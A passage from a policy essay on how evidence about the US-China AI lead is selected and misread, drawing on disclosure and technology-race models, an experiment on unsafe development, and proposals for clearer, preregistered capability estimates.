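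The dilemma is a stronger argument for gathering evidence than for either speed or delay. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two ways to ease it. Governments and companies can agree in advance which test results would trigger which precautions, or require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Either policy could work whether the results are alarming or reassuring. But the tests would have to be able to detect the danger, and testers would have to repeat them for each major new model. If models keep setting records on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate, that would mean testing about every seven or eight weeks.

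## Why speakers select evidence, and what has checked them

Testing AI models every few weeks would give governments fresher evidence, but it would also give speakers more results to choose from. Listeners can correct for selective evidence only if they can tell what a speaker has left out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) worked out when listeners can tell this.

### What silence reveals

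In Milgrom's model, a salesman earns more the more he sells. He has data about his product and can withhold any of it, but he cannot lie about it. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and can detect any withholding. Milgrom proved that under these conditions the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

In an invented example, an official has tested a rival country's AI model and given it a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely beforehand. The official wants the public to think the rival is strong. If people respond to silence by guessing the average, 5.5, an official with a score of 6 or more gains by publishing it. Once people realize this, they take silence to mean a score of 1 to 5, which averages 3, so officials with a 4 or 5 now want to publish too. Silence then means 1 to 3, which averages 2, so an official with a 3 also gains by publishing.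 By the same reasoning, so does an official with a 2. Only an official with a 1 has nothing to gain, so people can infer from silence that the score is 1.

When a technology is secret, listeners usually don't know what evidence exists. Until the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, senators could not ask what U-2 photographs had failed to show, because they had never heard of the plane. When a technology is new, perhaps nobody has run the relevant test yet. Because silence has an innocent explanation in both cases, speakers can more easily withhold inconvenient results.

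Suppose half the officials in the example have no test result at all. Officials with scores of 5 or more still publish, but those with 1 to 4 keep quiet, and the public reasonably takes silence to mean about 4.6. An official with a 1 has therefore made the rival look much stronger than it is without saying anything. (Milgrom mentioned the case of a buyer who cannot verify how much data the seller has, but did not explore it.)

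Listeners also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and found that the salesman may report just the most favorable ones. This buyer is not fooled, because he assumes the other facts are no better than the worst one he heard. People who read a single number in a headline would have to make the same assumption to avoid being fooled.

Listeners who know what a speaker could have reported can sometimes infer a weakness from what is missing. In July 2026 Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, none of them on hacking. A suspicious reader would have guessed that K3 was weak at hacking, and a British and American test soon showed that it was well behind. The guess could have been wrong, since a company might have other reasons not to advertise its model's hacking skills.

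Most people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers did not distrust silence enough unless they got repeated feedback. Voters get very little feedback about a rival's capabilities. The missile gap took about four years to disprove, and newspapers took about ten to write off Japan's Fifth Generation project.

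### Quoting the highest of nine estimates

Selecting evidence can mislead people even if every estimate is competent and unbiased. Suppose nine testers independently estimate one country's lead over another, in months. Their methods are equally accurate, and their errors follow the usual bell curve. On average, the highest of the nine estimates will exceed the truth by about 1.5 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical size of one tester's error.

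If the true lead is seven months and the standard deviation is two, someone who always quotes the highest estimate will report a lead of about ten months. Someone who always quotes the lowest will report about four. The exaggeration grows with the number of estimates:

| Estimates available | Average error of the highest, in standard deviations | In months, if one standard deviation is two months |
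|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The average of all nine estimates doesn't tend to be too high or too low, and its typical error is only about 0.7 months.

Estimates of AI are less independent than this, because testers often use the same benchmarks. If the nine testers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.05 standard deviations instead of 1.5. Averaging also helps less, because it cannot remove an error that all the testers share, and the typical error of the average rises to 1.5 months. A model may really be better at mathematics than at hacking, so part of the spread between scores on benchmarks in different subjects is not error.

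If nine researchers each publish an honest estimate and newspapers report the most striking one, readers are misled as badly as they would be by deliberate exaggeration. Milgrom describes the same effect, known as the winner's curse, at auctions. The company that wins the rights to an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the amount of oil. Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for this. Readers could similarly correct an estimate of a lead, but only if they knew how many other estimates there were.

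### A public message that frightens both sides

Some speakers can increase hostility between two countries without offering any evidence, even when everyone knows what they want. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, explain how. In their model, two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as building weapons, or a dovish one. The table gives the payoff to one country:

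| | The other is hawkish | The other is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Be hawkish | −c | g − c |
| Be dovish | −d | 0 |

Here c is the cost of being hawkish, which each country knows only for itself, g is the gain from being hawkish when the other is not, and d is the damage to a dovish country that faces a hawkish one. If p is the chance that the other country will be hawkish, then:

net gain from being hawkish = g − c + (d − g) × p

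When d is larger than g, each side's hostility encourages the other's. For example, if c = 5, g = 2 and d = 10, the net gain is 8p − 3, so a country turns hawkish when it thinks the other is more than 37.5 percent likely to do so.

Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. Unlike B, the extremist knows how reluctant A's leaders are to be hawkish, but can only make a public statement. In the equilibrium they describe, the extremist makes a provocative statement only when A's leaders are "weak moderates", who would stay dovish if left alone but will turn hawkish if frightened enough. B's leaders understand this, so they expect A to turn hawkish and very probably do so themselves. A's leaders expect that reaction, so they turn hawkish too.

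The extremist does harm even by staying silent. When there is no provocation, B's leaders conclude that A's leaders are not weak moderates, and become somewhat more hawkish than they would be if the extremist did not exist. Both countries end up worse off, even if A's leaders are very hawkish.

This suggests that correcting a false claim about a rival may not undo its effects, because each government reacts to what it expects the other to do. But the hawk's method fails if one side's aggression makes the other back down. In that case only a dovish extremist can influence events, for example by organizing a peace rally in A, which emboldens B and makes A back down.

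It is unclear which case fits AI. China's 2017 plan cited other countries' AI strategies as a reason to do more, which looks like mutual encouragement. But Steve Hsu reported in 2024 that many Chinese were content to let the Americans go first and then catch up, so American speed gave them no reason to hurry. The model also treats policy as a single choice between two actions, whereas governments make many choices about AI over years and can change course.

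### Why debate at home may not correct the error

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers expand too far, explains why critics often don't expose an inflated threat, even in a democracy. The groups that gain from expansion or military spending tend to be small, well organized and well informed, while the taxpayers who pay for it have little reason to study the subject. These groups also support each other's projects, so the country can end up doing more than any one of them wanted. To justify these projects, they spread exaggerated ideas about security, such as the idea that one small loss will lead to many more.

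The missile gap partly fits this account, since Senator Symington got his figures from a missile manufacturer. But Snyder expected democracies to resist such exaggerations better than most other states, because voters who suffer the consequences can remove their leaders. The 1960 election had the opposite effect, since Kennedy had more to gain from repeating the main estimate than from mentioning the dissents.

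A 2004 article by Chaim Kaufmann examined a later failure, when the Bush administration made its case for invading Iraq. Kaufmann argued that the administration controlled the secret intelligence and could choose what to release, and that people gave the president's claims extra weight because they concerned national security. The press, the opposition party and outside experts did too little to challenge those claims, especially after the shock of the September 11 attacks.

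The US government has no such monopoly on evidence about Chinese AI, because anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it. But available evidence helps only if people look at it. DeepSeek explained in its paper what its $5.6 million figure left out, and most journalists still did not mention it. Snyder's explanation may fit AI better than Kaufmann's, since the companies that want faster development know more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

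### When better knowledge makes a race more dangerous

More accurate information about a rival does not always make a technology race safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

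A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
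|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever they are close in capability, however strong they are. This is why knowing the rival's capability makes teams less safe in the second and third rows. In the last row, the teams are less hostile, and knowing the rival's capability makes them safer.

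These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it by adding luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how "decisive" the race is. A country with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

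Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When each country already knows its own capability, learning its rival's increases the risk only if the race is highly decisive. In their main example, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of countries competing less when they discover they are far apart outweighs the harm when they discover they are close. They also found that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters to everyone. This is worrying for AI, because the country in second place will use its systems too.

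So it matters how decisive a race to build AI would be. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's advances may only help its rivals advance too. If they are right, the race is not very decisive, and publishing accurate estimates of the gap should make the race safer. Others, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, think that whoever builds AGI first could gain a lasting advantage. If so, the race is highly decisive, and news that a rival is close is especially dangerous, even if true. The people who most often publicize a narrow lead tend to hold something like the second view.

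Both models assume that what the teams learn is true, but we can also use them to work out the effect of a false estimate. In the Armstrong model, when the teams know both capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it believes an inflated estimate of its rival's capability and concludes that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

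Overestimating a lead is dangerous too. In the model, a leader that is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is 0.5 ahead takes so much care that it loses to a rival taking no precautions, and disaster is certain. The model is very simple and these numbers are extreme, but the example shows that exaggerating a lead is not always the safer error.

A large lead may not be safe either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology before it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in earlier modeling, a larger gap between bitter enemies increased the risk.

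Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example, arguing that the United States built missiles quickly because it privately believed it was far behind. This explanation fits the years before 1961 fairly well, but not the building that continued afterwards. The United States also responded mostly by building more missiles, which is different from cutting corners on safety.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped may be more useful than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm prefers to stop if its rivals do too. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would therefore depend on verification as well as on measurements of the lead.

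### Does talk of a race start one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. A Transformer article based partly on later work with him says the story of a race for a decisive advantage is dangerous partly because it could become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe how that might happen. One country invests heavily because it believes it is in a race. Its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the first country takes the response as proof that it was right.

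There is some evidence for each step. Washington and Beijing have each cited the other's plans as a reason to do more. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the kind of effect the theory predicts.

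Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave once a race has begun. They paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice made a player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

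Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that choices would vary with attitudes to risk. The results supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development in the next round. The evidence about falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with safer choices in some conditions, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

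The experiment makes it more plausible that people take risks because they think a rival is taking them. But every participant was in a real race with rules set by the researchers, so the experiment could not show whether talk alone can start a race. The risks each player took also endangered only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

Two earlier episodes count against the strongest version of the claim, that talk of a race reliably creates one. American talk about Japan in the 1980s did not turn the Fifth Generation project into a successful rival. American warnings that China is racing to build AGI have multiplied since 2017, but there is still little public evidence that the Chinese government has started a crash program.

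#### The reply that the rivalry is real

Many people answer that China and the United States would compete no matter how anyone described their rivalry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe reasons for rivalry that do not depend on rhetoric. Shifts in power between countries have long made governments afraid of being overtaken. AI could shift power quickly, and it is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree widely about who is ahead. The possibility that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest might be enough by itself to start an arms race. Companies in both countries also hope to make large profits from AI eventually, which gives them a reason to hurry.

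This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole rivalry is a fiction. But Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If the rivalry has not yet become that kind of race, what each government believes about the other could still affect whether it does. Policies probably matter more than words, since China's leaders would resent American limits on chip exports even if no American official used the word "race".

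### Checks on selection

**Recorded dissent.** The dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 missile estimate gave readers good reason to doubt its main forecast, but not to suspect that even its lowest forecast was far too high. Dissent also has to reach the people who use the estimate, and RAND's analysts missed most of it. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, but the public version of the Iraq estimate left out the bureau's dissent.

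**Analytic standards.** After the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraq, Congress required common standards for intelligence analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007 and since revised, sets out these standards. It requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and say when and why a judgment has changed. It also defines words such as "likely" numerically; "likely" means 55 to 80 percent.

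An analyst following these rules in 1960 would have had to point out how much of the forecast rested on assumptions about Soviet needs. The assumptions could still have been wrong, but Congress might have noticed them sooner. ICD 203 applies only to analysis by the intelligence agencies, so it does not cover companies or CAISI. It also does not stop a politician from quoting one sentence of a balanced report.

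**Tests chosen in advance.** Testers who commit to a list of benchmarks before they see any scores cannot pick the nine most flattering results out of twenty. CAISI says it made such a commitment for DeepSeek V4. The list itself can still favor one side, so outsiders need to see it and the reasons for it. Advance commitment also helps readers interpret results. Because Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the predictions for their experiment, readers can see that the data did not support those predictions and that the more striking results came from a later search.

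An outside evaluator with no product to sell has less reason to favor a particular result, and a second evaluator can check the first. Epoch AI's index, for example, provided a check on CAISI's estimate of V4. But outsiders are not necessarily neutral, as the example of Team B shows, and evaluators of closed models depend on the developers for access.

A good test does little for public debate if its results are published late or only in part. In a letter of August 13, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused CAISI of no longer publishing some of its results (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish its findings "as appropriate". Citing press reports, Khanna wrote that CAISI's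 latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included such findings.

Khanna also complained that CAISI had no permanent director. Its head lost the job in April after four days, and the next resigned in July after three months. In the letter, Khanna asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to explain reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some of its assessments, and requested answers by September 1.

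The main accusation is fairly narrow, covering propaganda and censorship but not the capabilities of Chinese models. CAISI had published its joint hacking test of Kimi K3 only three weeks earlier, and the words "as appropriate" gave the agency some discretion. Still, CAISI had a clear instruction to study the subject, so people could reasonably ask what had happened to the results.

The silence is hard to interpret. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can interpret silence because he knows what the salesman wants, but the motive here is unclear. An administration that often warned about Chinese AI would normally have been glad to publish evidence of Chinese propaganda. Perhaps officials wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, or CAISI was short of staff, or the newer models had done better. An agency could avoid this guesswork by announcing which tests it will run and when, publishing every result,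 and giving a reason whenever it drops a test.

Khanna's letter has a weakness too. It warns that Chinese models are "potentially only 3-6 months behind" the leading American ones, without specifying the models or the measure. The range was plausible in August, after K3's release. But CAISI had estimated a gap of about eight months in May, and readers could not tell whether China had advanced since then or Khanna was using a different test.

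### What a usable estimate has to state

To avoid that confusion, an estimate of a lead should give its date, the models compared, the measure, the uncertainty and the main omissions. For DeepSeek V4, that would look like this:

| What to state | CAISI's estimate of V4 |
|---|---|
| Date | Published May 1, 2026, a week after V4's release |
| Models | V4, and GPT-5 from August 2025 as the American model closest to it in ability |
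| Measure | Ability on tests in five subjects, converted into months since the closest American model came out |
| Uncertainty | About eight months, with a margin of error of 28 points on V4's score; on Epoch AI's index, 6½ to 9 months depending on the rule |
| Omissions | Chinese models that CAISI had not tested, American models that were not yet public, and what V4 could do with better tools |

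A politician will not read out a table, but can summarize most of it in one sentence: "In May, the best Chinese model that the government had tested was about as good as an American model from eight months earlier." Anyone who heard this in August could have checked whether China had released a better model since May, and would have found K3.
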